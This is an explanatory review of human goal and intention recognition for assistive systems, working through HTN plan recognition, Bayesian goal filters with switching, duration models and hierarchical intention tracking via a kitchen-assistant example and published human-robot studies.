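| HTN | The methods for each compound task, and the preconditions and effects of each action |
| Temporal logic | A formula for each possible goal, and a map with the cost of moving between places |
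| Single-parent tree | The subtasks under each goal, with a separate copy of any subtask that two goals share |

Demonstrations can replace some of this work. The method in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* infers a temporal-logic formula from examples of people doing the task.

### Turning recognition into HTN planning

Höller, Behnke and colleagues (2018), in *Plan and Goal Recognition as HTN Planning*, showed that an ordinary HTN planner can recognise goals if the problem is rewritten for it. The rewriting has three steps:

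1. Add a new task at the very top, with one method for each candidate goal. When the planner chooses a method for this task, it chooses a goal.
2. Make a special copy of each observed action. The copies can run only in the order in which the assistant saw the actions, and the plan can't finish until all of them have run.
3. Wherever a method calls for an ordinary action, let the planner use either the action itself or its observed copy.

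An HTN planner can't add actions that no method calls for, so without the third step it couldn't use the copies. If the assistant has seen everything so far, ordinary actions can run only after the last copy. If it may have missed something, they can also run between copies. The finished plan gives the goal, the subtasks and the remaining actions. One run covers all the goals, whereas Ramírez and Geffner's method needs two plans for each goal.

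A hierarchy can also describe behaviour that a flat planning model can't, such as a cook taking out exactly as many bowls as they later fill, however many that is. But HTN planning is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can settle every problem in finite time, so recognisers run with a time limit.

To test the method, Höller and colleagues built a kitchen domain with 5 starters, 30 main dishes and 5 desserts. Every meal has a main dish and may have a starter, a dessert or both, which makes 1,080 combinations. Many of them begin with the same actions, and one three-course meal has more than 2 × 10³⁷ valid orderings. The planner solved 99% of the problems, with a median time of 3.7 seconds. When the researchers deleted a random fifth of the observations, it solved 85%. The actions it predicted were usually part of the real plan, but it left some out, probably because it tends to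 find short plans.

The other domain was Monroe, a standard set of emergency-response problems with ten types of goal, such as clearing a road or setting up a shelter. The recogniser usually identified the type of goal after a few actions but was much worse at identifying the details. The hardest goal was to provide heating for a particular person. The method for this goal looks up where the person is, brings electricity there and turns on the heat, so the person never appears in the plan. If two people are in the same building, no recogniser could tell which one the heating is for. Likewise, an assistant can't tell from the chopping whether the soup is for the cook or for a guest.

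### One stray action

*A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition* (Zhang, Ip and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in this approach. The planner can establish only whether a goal is compatible with the observations, and every observed action has to fit. Suppose the cook picks up an onion, chops it, picks up a plate and then goes back to the soup. If no method for soup includes picking up a plate, the recogniser rules out soup, however well the other actions fit.

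They demonstrated this with a cook making spaghetti carbonara. The original recogniser identified the dish correctly. When they inserted one extra action, adding milk to a second pan, it inferred that the cook was making both carbonara and vanilla pudding. When the extra action was instead adding spaghetti to a third pan, it found no explanation.

A recogniser that picks the goal with the shortest plan can also choose the wrong goal when several goals fit. Suppose soup normally takes 6 steps, but takes at least 9 if the plan has to include what the cook has already done. Salad takes 10 steps, and the shortest way to make it already includes those actions. The recogniser picks soup because 9 is less than 10. But salad is the more likely goal, because the cook's actions add three steps to making soup and none to making salad.

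### From methods to a likelihood

Zhang and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with a likelihood for each goal. Their model of how a goal leads to the observed actions has three stages.

The model applies the Boltzmann formula to methods instead of actions. It assumes that a person chooses method m for a compound task with probability proportional to exp(−β × c(m)), where the cost c(m) can be the number of subtasks. In the kitchen network, soup from a carton has three subtasks and soup with home-made stock has five. At β = 0.5, exp(−1.5) is 0.223 and exp(−2.5) is 0.082, so the cook uses the carton with probability 0.73 and makes the stock with probability 0.27. If a plan involves several such choices, the model multiplies their probabilities.

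**Putting the actions in order.** At each step, the person picks at random from the actions currently possible. A cook making soup from a carton can start by washing vegetables or pouring stock, so each has probability 1/2. After washing, they can chop or pour, again with probability 1/2 each. If they chop, only one action is possible at each later step. The order wash, chop, pour, turn on, add therefore has probability 1/4. The order wash, pour, chop, turn on, add has probability 1/8 because it includes a third choice between two actions.

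**Observing part of the plan.** The assistant doesn't know how far through the plan the person is. In a plan of n actions, the person could have reached any of n + 1 points, including the start. If the assistant has seen every action so far and each point is equally likely, the probability that a cook with a five-action plan has done exactly two actions is 1/6. A shorter plan therefore scores slightly higher than a longer one when both fit the observations. If the assistant may have missed some actions, the model instead adds up all the ways the observations could match the plan in order.

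The exact likelihood is a sum over every combination of methods and orderings, which is too large to compute for a real kitchen. Like Ramírez and Geffner, Zhang and colleagues let single plans stand in for the whole sum:

P(O | G) ≈ (the probability of the best plan for G that fits the observations) ÷ (the probability of the best plan for G overall)

"Best" here means most probable, and only the top line includes the third stage. Suppose the cook has washed and chopped some vegetables:

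| | Soup | Salad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Method | 0.73 | 1 |
| Best order that fits | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Exactly two actions done | 1/6 | 1/5 |
| Best plan that fits | 0.030 | 0.050 |
| Best plan overall | 0.183 | 0.500 |
| Ratio | 0.17 | 0.10 |

With equal priors, the probability of soup is about 63%. This example also shows a weakness in the approximation. Salad has a low ratio because its most probable order begins with the dressing, which leaves only one possible action at each later step. If the assistant sums over all the methods and orderings instead, the likelihoods are 0.040 for soup and 0.050 for salad, which puts salad slightly ahead.

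In practice, the planner returns the shortest plan, which may not be the most probable one. A short plan can be less probable than a longer one if it requires more choices between methods, because each choice lowers the plan's probability.

The model allows for stray actions by letting the person insert actions that aren't part of any method. If the cook picks up a plate after the chopping, the likelihood of soup falls from 0.17 to 0.03. The likelihood of salad falls by nearly the same factor, so the belief in soup hardly changes. This is a sensible response to an irrelevant plate, but so far it exists only in theory, because it needs a planner that can insert extra actions and Zhang and colleagues did not have one. Their carbonara test shows how the older recogniser fails, and their own program would also have to discard any goal whose methods can't account for every observed action.

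### What the kitchen tests found

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with the 2018 recogniser on the kitchen domain. They used the planner to generate up to five meals that fitted the observations, starting with the one with the shortest plan, and then ranked them. They also tried a simplified version that replaces the three stages with exp(−cost), so that only the difference in cost between the two plans matters. The table shows the results when the recognisers were given every action up to a given point.

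| Share of the plan seen | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three-stage: true meal ranked first | 10.5% | 44.0% | 75.5% | 80.3% |
| Simplified: true meal ranked first | 6.0% | 32.6% | 80.9% | 91.3% |
| 2018 recogniser: single answer correct | 6.0% | 32.6% | 80.9% | 91.5% |
| Three-stage: true meal in top three | 19.8% | 71.8% | 97.4% | 96.3% |
| Simplified: true meal in top three | 12.7% | 56.0% | 95.8% | 98.9% |
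| Both versions: true meal among the five proposals | 22.3% | 72.9% | 99.8% | 100% |

The three-stage method did better than the 2018 recogniser early in the meal and worse later. Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the test meals, which were generated by a planning program that tended to produce low-cost plans. The 2018 recogniser also looks for a low-cost plan, so its assumption matches the simulated cook's behaviour, while the three-stage model allows for cooks who don't take the lowest-cost route. Zhang and colleagues describe the simulated behaviour as cost-optimal, but Höller and colleagues, who built the domain, note that their generator didn't guarantee optimal plans.

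The test settings made this mismatch larger. They gave every method the same cost, so the model treated a cook as equally likely to make stock from bones or open a carton. The 0.73 and 0.27 in the example above would both have been 0.5. Only the third stage still favoured short plans, and it did so weakly, scoring a plan of 36 actions about 11% higher than one of 40. The ordering stage may also have added noise, because a kitchen plan has an enormous number of possible orders and the ratio depends on which one the planner returns.

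The simplified version's first choices were almost exactly as accurate as the 2018 recogniser's. A dessert that the cook hasn't started makes both plans longer by the same amount, so the simplified score is the same with or without it. The first choice is then probably the meal the planner proposed first, which is the one with the shortest plan. Late in the meal this choice is usually right, because the cook has started most of the dishes by then.

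When the researchers removed a random fifth of the actions, the early advantage almost disappeared. With 20% of the plan carried out, the three-stage method ranked the true meal first in 4.9% of cases, against 4.0% for the 2018 recogniser. At 40%, the two were level at about 22%. At 80%, the 2018 recogniser led by 86.0% to 66.0%.

The strongest argument for keeping several candidates is that an average of 3.1 meals still fitted the observations when 80% of the plan was visible. The top-three scores also support this, but they can't be compared fairly with the 2018 recogniser's score because it gets only one guess. Early on, the bigger problem was finding the right candidates. With 20% of the plan visible, the true meal was among the five proposals only 22.3% of the time, so no ranking method could have identified it more often. The probabilistic methods also took an average of 23.9 seconds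 per problem, compared with 5.1 seconds.

On Monroe, with 10% of the plan visible, the new method had the true goal among its top three guesses 65% of the time, compared with 30% for the older recogniser, which again had only one guess. At 20%, the figures were 90% and 65%, and at 30% both methods reached 100%. These plans average fewer than ten actions, so 10% is about one action. Monroe goals are much easier to recognise than meals that share a long beginning, because they start to differ after a few actions. The comparison also leaves out problems the older recogniser took too long to solve.

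### Whether people plan in levels

Both kitchen recognisers assume that the person breaks tasks down roughly as the designer did. Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023), in *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, studied how people choose subgoals. They had 806 people learn to navigate small networks of locations, seeing only the connections from their current location. They then asked each person which location they would pass through on the way from one point to another.

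People tended to choose locations that would make the route easier to plan. A model based on how long a search program would take to find the route predicted their choices better than two rival theories of optimal subgoals. A simple rule that favours locations lying on many of the shortest routes predicted them even better. In the kitchen, a bowl of chopped vegetables is a similar halfway point, because it is a step towards making both soup and salad. People who chose subgoals more often also took shorter routes, although the correlation was modest (−0.29).

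In a later experiment, Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, made the hierarchy visible by asking 171 people with little or no programming experience to write programs that steered a robot to a set of lights. A program could contain subroutines, named sequences of instructions that the robot can repeat. The researchers paid more for shorter programs. People favoured short programs and short routes, but they also reused the same subroutine more than either preference would predict. In one task, a solution that used a single subroutine three times was more common than an equally short one that took the robot fewer steps. The best model of people's choices combined a preference for fewer steps with a rule that each use of a subroutine makes the next use more likely.

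Zhang and colleagues rightly cite this experiment as support for their assumption that people prefer methods that take less effort. But their formula treats each choice of method as independent of the last, so it leaves out the preference for reuse. A cook who has just peeled, halved and sliced one onion will probably do the next one the same way. A recogniser could allow for this by raising the probability of any method the person has already used.

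Both experiments asked people to name subgoals or write subroutines, which may have led them to plan in a more structured way than they would when cooking. A real cook may also divide the work into different subtasks than the designer did. For example, a cook might sensibly do everything that needs the sharp knife before washing it, but "use the knife" is not a task in the network.

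## Updating the estimate as the task goes on

A task network describes how the work can unfold, but the assistant still has to update its belief as the cook works. If the model assumes a fixed goal, the assistant may have to observe several actions before its belief reflects a change of goal.

Suppose that after a run of soup-making actions, the belief is 0.998 for soup and 0.001 each for salad and smoothie. The cook then finds that there is no stock and starts tearing lettuce. At any step, a cook making salad does this with probability 0.6, and a cook making either of the other dishes does it with probability 0.05. Each handful therefore multiplies the odds of salad by 12, starting from 1 to 999. Assuming the goal is fixed, the probability of salad reaches 1% after one handful, 13% after two and 63% after three. The delay grows with the amount of earlier evidence. If the belief in salad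 had fallen to one in a million, the cook would have to tear lettuce six times before salad became the most likely goal.

### Predict, then correct

The usual remedy is to treat the goal as the hidden state of a hidden Markov model. The assistant can't see the goal, but it can see the person's actions, which the goal makes more or less likely. In this model, the next goal depends only on the current one, and once the goal is known, earlier actions don't help predict the next one. That action's likelihood can still depend on what is in the pot or on the worktop.

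Each update then has two steps:

1. **Predict.** Before using the new action, allow for the chance that the goal has changed. The predicted belief in goal g is the sum, over every possible previous goal g′, of P(g | g′) × the old belief in g′.
2. **Correct.** Apply Bayes' rule as before, with the predicted beliefs as the prior.

The transition model P(g | g′) is new here. In its simplest form, the person keeps the same goal with probability κ, the persistence probability, and otherwise moves to one of the other m − 1 goals with equal probability:

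P(g | g′) = κ if g = g′, and (1 − κ) ÷ (m − 1) if not

With three dishes and κ = 0.9, the first handful of lettuce has this effect:

| | Soup | Salad | Smoothie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old belief | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| After predicting | 0.898 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| Likelihood of tearing lettuce | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| New belief | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.03 |

The prediction step raises the belief in salad fiftyfold before the cook has touched the lettuce, so the evidence no longer has to overcome odds of a thousand to one. A higher κ gives a slower response:

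| κ | Salad after one handful | After two | After three | Soup after one handful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (fixed goal) | 1% | 13% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.99 | 7% | 48% | 92% | 93% |
| 0.9 | 39% | 88% | 98% | 58% |

The last column shows the drawback of the filter with κ = 0.9. If the cook was only tearing a few leaves to garnish the soup, or picked up the lettuce by mistake, the belief in soup still drops from almost certain to 58%, while under the fixed-goal filter it hardly changes. One stir of the pot, if it favours soup by 12 to 1, brings the belief back up to 93%, but an assistant that acts on the estimate may already have put the stock away. A low κ also limits how confident the assistant can become. If every action favours soup by 12 to 1 and κ is 0.9, the belief in soup never settles above 99%, however long the cook keeps making soup.

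The equal split among the other goals is a default for when the designer has no better information. A cook who gives up on soup already has chopped vegetables, so salad is a more natural next choice than a smoothie. If nine in ten cooks who abandon soup turn to salad, the first handful of lettuce raises the estimated probability of salad to over 50%, compared with 39% under the equal split.

Another way to stop old evidence from dominating is to discard it, as *Online Intention Prediction via Control-Informed Learning* (2026) does by using only a limited window of recent observations. Choosing the window's length involves the same trade-off as choosing κ, since a longer window filters out more noise but is slower to follow a change of goal. However, a window gives each action full weight until it drops out, whereas κ reduces the influence of old actions gradually, and faster when new actions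 contradict them.

### The filter on a robot arm

Jain and Argall, in *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, tested this kind of filter on people steering a robot arm with a joystick. They set the chance of a goal change at each step to 0.1 (κ = 0.9). One version of their filter used only the arm's distance from each object. The other also used the joystick commands, scoring them with the Boltzmann formula by how closely they matched the movement an automatic controller would make towards each object. Because joystick movements are jerky and full of corrections, they averaged the observations over two seconds.

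The filter combines the two kinds of evidence by multiplying their likelihoods. This is correct only if they are independent once the goal is known, and they aren't quite. Pushing the joystick towards a cup also moves the arm closer to the cup, so the filter counts some of the evidence twice.

Twelve novices did three object-fetching tasks and one that involved pouring and placing. For each task, they did an extra trial in which they changed goal partway through. Jain and Argall compared their filter with a memory-based method, which scores the whole path so far and assumes a single goal. They measured log loss, the average of −log(the probability given to the true goal), which is high for confident mistakes. Giving the true goal 1% gives a loss of 4.6, and giving it 40% gives a loss of 0.9. The memory-based method was often confidently wrong after the goal changed, and the filter with both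 kinds of evidence had a significantly lower loss on those trials.

The results were less clear for the share of time that each method was both right and confident. The filter did better when the goal changed and the memory-based method did better when it didn't, but neither difference was statistically significant. The memory-based method also tended to settle on the correct goal sooner. A filter that allows for change therefore seems to avoid the worst errors after a switch, but to settle on the correct goal more slowly when there is no switch.

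When the filter's estimate controlled how much the robot helped, people finished faster than they did unaided, and faster still when the filter used joystick commands as well as distance. But everyone did the unaided trials first, then the distance-only version, then the version with both, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Others have since used similar filters with different evidence. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) combines the direction of the joystick with the person's gaze. It uses gaze data only from fixations, when the eyes move at less than 30 degrees per second for at least a tenth of a second, because people see little during the rapid jumps between fixations. Ong, Quieta and Basura, in *Intention Inference in a Dynamic Multi-Goal Environment*, inferred the goals of people controlling a nurse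 in a simulated hospital, where emergencies interrupt the planned work. They used the belief over goals to forecast the nurse's path, which a robot in the same corridor would need to stay out of the way.

### Whether people update like this

The 2009 study of inverse planning by Baker and colleagues compared several of these assumptions with human judgement. Sixteen people watched animated agents move through simple mazes with three marked destinations. The animation paused partway, and they rated how likely each destination was. The researchers compared the ratings with four models:

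- a fixed-goal model
- a switching model, with a parameter that plays the part of 1 − κ
- a subgoal model, in which the agent may pass through one intermediate point on the way to a fixed destination
- a last-move rule, which looks only at the agent's latest step.

The most informative mazes had a wall with a gap in it. The gap was the quicker route to destination B, so when an agent went round the wall instead, people rated destination A about twice as likely as B. The last-move rule did not reproduce this judgement, because the latest step pointed equally towards both destinations. If the agent then stepped clearly towards B, people immediately rated B as more likely, while the fixed-goal model still rated A as more likely. Only the switching model matched both judgements well.

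In a second experiment, 16 other people saw the agent's whole path, then judged what its goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw an agent reach its destination one or more times, then predicted its route from a new starting point. The table gives each model's correlation with people's answers.

| Task | Fixed goal | Switching | Subgoal | Last move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
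| Judge the current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Judge an earlier goal | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Predict a new route | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The switching model's lead over the last-move rule in the first task is small because the two give the same answer for most paths. They differ mainly when the latest step is ambiguous but the earlier path is not, which is common in a kitchen. A cook who picks up a knife could be making soup or salad, so the assistant needs to remember that the cook had already filled a pot with water, which suggests soup.

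The third task shows when switching is the wrong explanation. Some agents went out of their way to pass through the same spot every time. People inferred that the agent meant to visit that spot, and predicted that it would do so again from a new starting point. The switching model treated each detour as an arbitrary change of goal, so it gave no basis for predicting another. Similarly, if a cook always breaks off from making soup to feed the cat, an assistant with only a flat switching model will fail to predict the interruption, however often it has happened before.

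In the first task, the fixed-goal model fitted best with a rationality parameter β of 0.5, and the switching model with β = 2. The fixed-goal model can account for a sharp turn only as noise, so its best fit describes a less efficient agent. An assistant that assumes a fixed goal when fitting β to a cook's behaviour may therefore conclude that the cook is careless when they only changed their mind. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) allows the goal to switch and estimates it together with a parameter for uncertain motion. It reports better predictions than methods that hold these fixed.

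People's apparent willingness to infer a change of goal also varied with the task. The best-fitting switching parameter was 0.25 for judgements of current goals and 0.65 for judgements of earlier ones. The instructions may explain part of this difference, because people judging earlier goals were told that scientists were unsure how the agents decided where to go. All three experiments used simple mazes and measured agreement with human observers, who can be wrong about the goal. The results support the switching model as an account of how people interpret behaviour, but they don't establish what κ should be for tasks in a kitchen.

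### κ depends on the clock

How long a person is assumed to keep a goal depends on both κ and how often the filter updates. The average number of updates before a goal changes is 1 ÷ (1 − κ), so κ = 0.99 implies an average stay of 100 updates. If the assistant updates once per action and the cook acts every 20 seconds, that is 33 minutes. *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) used the same value with 30 updates a second, which makes the average stay 3.3 seconds. Under that model, a person has only a 5% chance of keeping one goal for ten seconds. An average stay of five minutes at that rate would require a κ of about 0.9999.

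A mismatch matters most when the person isn't acting. Suppose κ is 0.9, the filter updates every second, and the cook stands still for ten seconds. If standing still is equally likely under every goal, the correction step leaves the belief unchanged, but the prediction step keeps moving probability from soup to the other dishes. The probability of soup falls from 99.8% to 46% without any evidence against it. The designer can avoid this by updating only when the cook acts, or by choosing κ from the average time people spend on a goal.

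A fast clock can also lead to overcounting, because successive video frames are nearly the same observation. If each frame favours salad by 1.1 to 1, a filter that treats 30 frames as independent multiplies the odds by 17 in a second, which is more than the handful of lettuce contributed earlier. Huang and colleagues' tracker became overly sensitive when they predicted each wrist position from the exact position measured just before, so they changed the calculation to allow more uncertainty. A κ that is too low to match how long people actually keep a goal may partly compensate for overcounting, because it stops the belief from becoming too extreme.

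### How long a subtask lasts

Even when a constant κ gives the right average duration, it implies that the person is equally likely to stop at every step, whether they have just started or have been at it for an hour. As *Small Variance Asymptotics for Non-Parametric Online Robot Learning* (2016) explains, the length of a stay then follows a geometric distribution. The most probable length is therefore always one step, but a task like chopping vegetables might usually take about five minutes, and almost never five seconds.

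A hidden semi-Markov model describes durations directly. In the common explicit-duration version, the probability of moving from a subtask to itself is zero. The model draws each subtask's duration from a distribution, such as a bell curve centred on five minutes, and moves to a different subtask when that time is up. *Sensor Data for Human Activity Recognition* (2020) compares the two models for recognising everyday activities, and the essential difference is that the semi-Markov model has an extra variable for the length of the current activity.

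Suppose chopping takes four, five or six minutes with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Its hazard at a given minute is the chance that it ends then, if it has lasted that long. The hazard is zero for the first three minutes, then 0.25 at four minutes, 0.67 at five and 1 at six. In effect, κ starts at 1 and falls as the chopping goes on. The assistant can therefore ignore a brief glance at the fridge after one minute, but treat the same glance after five minutes as a likely change of subtask. It can also have the stock within reach by minute four.

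For this extra accuracy, the assistant has to track how long the current subtask has lasted as well as which one it is, and it needs data on durations. If some cooks are much faster than others, the robot-learning paper recommends a mixture of several bell curves, because a single curve would describe neither group well. A subtask ends when the vegetables are ready, so if the camera can see three whole carrots on the board, that should count for more than the time elapsed.

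*Joint Prediction of Human Motions and Actions in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Bulanti, Carfi and Mastrogiovanni, 2026) includes durations in a hierarchical filter that also handles overlapping actions, such as holding a bowl with one hand while reaching for a spoon with the other. Its formulas use hazards to prevent implausibly short segments. The experiment tested how well the system predicted and recognised the movements of a simulated arm reaching between three target areas. Every movement lasted exactly 251 time steps, so the experiment couldn't show whether modelling durations helps.

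### What a pause can mean

Duration models treat time as a property of the subtask, but hesitation before an action can also be evidence about the goal. If the cook stares into the cupboard for ten seconds before taking the pot, they may be choosing between two ways to make the soup, whereas someone making their usual salad would not need to stop and think.

In *Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference*, Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky (2024) studied this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes to marked squares. They calculated the likelihood by multiplying a probability for the actions by a probability for the thinking times. Ninety-five people first solved puzzles, then guessed which of two squares another player was aiming for. In some puzzles, one square was easy to reach and the other was difficult or impossible.

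Before seeing any moves, participants gave the easy square an average probability of 0.69. This rose to 0.86 after a move that followed a short pause, but only to 0.75 when the same move followed a long pause. Treating a long pause as evidence for the harder goal was sensible, because people playing the game themselves paused for an average of 2.8 seconds when aiming for the easy goal and 7.8 seconds when aiming for the harder one.

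In other puzzles, the player might have paused to choose between two routes to the same square. The length of the pause made almost no difference there, with average ratings of 0.58 and 0.56. Actions that distinguished the goals had a much larger effect. Moving one way raised the average rating of one square from 0.56 to 0.81, and moving the other way lowered it to 0.24. Over all the puzzles, adding timing to the best model did not improve its predictions of people's judgements. It helped in the puzzles with an easy goal and made the predictions slightly worse in the others.

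A kitchen assistant should probably use pauses as evidence mainly when the cook's actions fit several goals, and even then cautiously. People solving the puzzles had nothing to do but think, whereas a cook who stops for ten seconds may be reading a message.

### Passing evidence up a tree and belief down

The filter described so far tracks one level, such as the dish or the subtask. Huang and colleagues' method, Hierarchical Intention Tracking, runs a filter at every level of a tree and connects the filters. A kitchen version might have two dishes, soup and salad. Soup has the subtasks "chop for soup" and "heat stock", and salad has "chop for salad" and "make dressing". Chopping appears twice because each subtask can have only one parent. The assistant gives soup a probability of 0.6 and, given either dish, gives chopping a probability of 0.9. The cook then reaches for the olive oil.

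The assistant first predicts the subtasks separately for each dish:

P(subtask now | dish) = the sum, over each previous subtask of that dish, of P(subtask now | previous subtask, dish) × P(previous subtask | dish)

Every probability here is also conditional on the observations so far. The equation printed in the paper omits the first factor, the transition probability, though the paper defines it a few lines later. Without it, the sum would equal 1 for every subtask and the tracker would lose what it had already learned about them. With κ = 0.8 for subtasks, the probability of chopping falls from 0.9 to 0.74 for either dish, and the probability of the other subtask rises from 0.1 to 0.26.

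Next, the assistant passes the evidence up the tree from subtasks to dishes. The likelihood for a dish is the average of its subtasks' likelihoods, weighted by the predictions. If a cook making dressing reaches for the oil with probability 0.7 and a cook doing any other subtask does so with probability 0.1, the likelihood is 0.1 for soup and 0.26 for salad. The assistant then updates its belief about the dish in the usual two steps. With κ = 0.95 at this level, the probability of salad rises from 0.40 to 0.64.

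Finally, belief comes down. The assistant corrects its predictions for the subtasks of each dish and multiplies them by the new probability of that dish:

| | Chop for soup | Heat stock | Chop for salad | Make dressing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief before | 0.540 | 0.060 | 0.360 | 0.040 |
| Predicted, given the dish | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Likelihood of reaching for oil | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
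| Belief after | 0.266 | 0.094 | 0.185 | 0.455 |

A single movement has changed the estimate at both levels. The assistant can also add the two chopping entries to get a 0.45 probability that the cook is still chopping, whatever the dish. It keeps estimating the salad subtasks even while soup is the most likely dish, so it doesn't have to estimate them from scratch if the cook switches.

Higher levels should usually have a larger κ. Huang, Mun and colleagues (2022) expected this in an earlier pilot, *Hierarchical Intention Tracking for Robust Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Assembly Tasks*, because people change their higher-level intentions less often. They also kept a non-zero probability for subtasks that the person had already finished, in case the robot failed and one had to be redone. Despite the expected difference between levels, the 2025 system uses κ = 0.99 at both. Much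 of its stability comes from waiting periods. For example, the robot registers that the person is working on a part only after the probability has stayed above 0.8 for two seconds.

### A second tree to catch misreadings

In the real system, a person and a robot assemble four pairs of electrical connectors. The person lines up the two halves of each pair, taking the pairs in any order, and the robot pushes the halves together. The lower level of the tree contains the places the person's hand might be heading: the four connectors, an area with spare parts, and the robot itself. The upper level has two intentions. In "coexistence", the person wants to work undisturbed, and in "cooperation", they want to take hold of the robot and guide it to a failed connection. The robot is grouped under cooperation and all the other places under coexistence. Two cameras follow the person's right wrist, and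 the filter assumes the wrist moves towards the person's goal at about its recent speed, with some random variation.

A hand that passes near the robot on its way to a connector can look like a request for cooperation. If the system infers cooperation, the robot stops avoiding the hand and moves towards it, which is alarming if the inference is wrong. The system therefore switches to a second tree as the robot approaches. Its lower level is the same, but its upper level distinguishes "normal" from "abnormal" cooperation. If the hand heads for one of the other places for more than a second, the robot goes back to its own work. If the person takes hold of the robot, the contact confirms the inference.

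The second tree divides the same six places in the same way and uses the same wrist measurements, so it is not an independent check, and an error in the camera tracking could cause errors in both trees. It works because the person keeps moving and their later movements provide new evidence. The robot's own approach may complicate that evidence, because the robot gets closer to the hand whether or not the person is reaching for it. *GUIDER 2.0* (2026) instead trains a separate component to recognise the moment of a switch.

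### What the ten-person study showed

Ten people used the tracker with and without its second tree. They also used two simpler robots, one that inferred which part the person was working on but offered no way to repair a failure, and one that did nothing unless the person guided it by hand. Each person did six trials with each system. Huang and colleagues added small random errors to where the robot pushed, so that some connections would fail.

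| System | Time | Average force by the person | Person's energy | Failures left per trial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tracking, no repairs | 103 s | – | – | 1.84 |
| Hand guidance only | 64 s | 9.42 N | 31.8 J | 0 |
| One tree | 171 s | 1.33 N | 13.4 J | 0 |
| Two trees | 167 s | 1.03 N | 8.9 J | 0 |

Neither the full system nor hand guidance left any failed connections. With the full system, people used about a ninth of the force that hand guidance required, but the task took 167 seconds instead of 64. The robot without repairs had only one attempt at each part, so its failures show that people need a way to fix mistakes, but they are weak evidence of how well it recognised intentions. The reduction in force follows largely from the design, since the robot did most of the pushing.

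Some of the time difference comes from a safety limit that held the robot to 30% of its maximum speed. In the 2022 pilot, where hand guidance was also much faster (35 seconds against 97), the researchers warned that the speed limit made the comparison unfair. A faster robot that slowed down only near people might close much of the gap. The full system also took about a minute longer than the tracking robot without repairs. Speed limits don't explain that difference, which includes the time people spent on repairs and the time the robot spent on unwanted approaches.

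In 54 of the 116 trials with either version, the person at least once turned out not to want the cooperation that the system had inferred, sometimes because they had changed their mind. In those trials, the second tree reduced the average time from 202 seconds to 178 and the force from 1.72 newtons to 1.02. The standard errors on the times were 39 and 29 seconds, so the time saving could easily be chance. People rated the robot's understanding of how they wanted to interact at 4.7 out of 5 with the second tree and 3.7 without it, a statistically significant difference.

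The study didn't compare the system with a single-level tracker that offered the same repairs, or with one that assumed a fixed goal, so it can't show how much the hierarchy or the allowance for change contributed. In one trial that the paper examines in detail, the system identified the correct task in 90% of video frames and the correct type of interaction in 88%. Participants rated the two-tree system more efficient than hand guidance (2.7 versus 2.0), even though it took more than twice as long. They may have been judging their own effort more than the time taken.

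## Noticing that the person has changed goal

With a filter that allows for changes of goal, an assistant can shift its belief from soup to salad after seeing the cook use a few handfuls of lettuce. But that belief is only a probability for each dish, so the assistant can't tell from it why the cook stopped making soup or which earlier actions still matter.

### Five reasons to open the fridge

Suppose a cook who is making soup stops chopping and opens the fridge. At least five different events could explain this:

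| Event | Why the cook opened the fridge | Later evidence | Cost of misreading it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch | There is no stock, so they want lettuce for a salad | The next steps fit salad, and the soup steps stop | The assistant keeps heating stock that nobody needs |
| Mistake | They thought the stock was in there | They shut the door and try the cupboard | The assistant starts on a dish the cook never wanted |
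| Interruption | A child wants a glass of milk | They pick up the knife and carry on with the same carrot | The assistant clears away half-chopped vegetables |
| Two goals in turn | They are making salad as well, while the soup simmers | They go back to stir the soup | The assistant stops watching the soup, and it burns |
| Abandonment | They are putting the vegetables away and will order a pizza | No soup step follows, even when one would be easy | The stove stays on |

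Some explanations for a change in behaviour take longer to confirm than others. People often reverse a mistake within an action or two, but an interruption can last ten minutes and look just like an abandoned goal until the cook comes back. If the cook is pursuing two goals in turn, the assistant may have to wait until the salad is finished to be sure that the cook still wants the soup.

Real systems have confused several of these events. In the carbonara test by Zhang and colleagues, the older recogniser treated a stray splash of milk as evidence of a second goal. In the connector-assembly study, people on their way to guide the robot by hand sometimes turned back briefly to realign the parts. Huang and colleagues list this as one way their tracker could misjudge whether the person wanted to cooperate.

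### When a goal goes quiet

Abandonment is hard to detect because the evidence for it is that the person doesn't take expected actions. Geib and Goldman (2003) proposed a test for it in *Recognition plan/goal abandonment*, a patent application about protecting computer systems from intruders. They criticise earlier recognisers for avoiding the problem. Some considered only the person's current goal. Others assumed that people always return to a goal after an interruption, or that they will say when they have given up. Relying on people to say so burdens the user, and it fails if the user is a hacker. A recogniser that never closes abandoned plans also slows down, because it keeps searching for ways to complete a growing number of them.

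Geib and Goldman use a model in which nobody abandons a goal, and look for signs that it no longer fits what the person is doing. For example, they estimate how likely it is that the cook would have gone this long without doing anything for the soup if the cook still wanted it. Modelling abandonment directly would mean considering, after each action, every combination of goals the person might have dropped. With ten open goals, that makes 1,024 possibilities per step, and the designer would need a probability for each.

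P(no soup action | still making soup) = the product, over each step since the last soup action, of (1 − m ÷ n)

Here n is the number of pending actions and m is the number of them that serve the soup. The formula assumes that the person is equally likely to choose any pending action. If half of the pending actions serve the soup, the probability falls below 5% after five actions without a soup step. If a quarter do, it takes 11 actions, and if a tenth do, it takes 29. The assistant should therefore wait for more actions before concluding that a cook with many other things to do has abandoned the soup.

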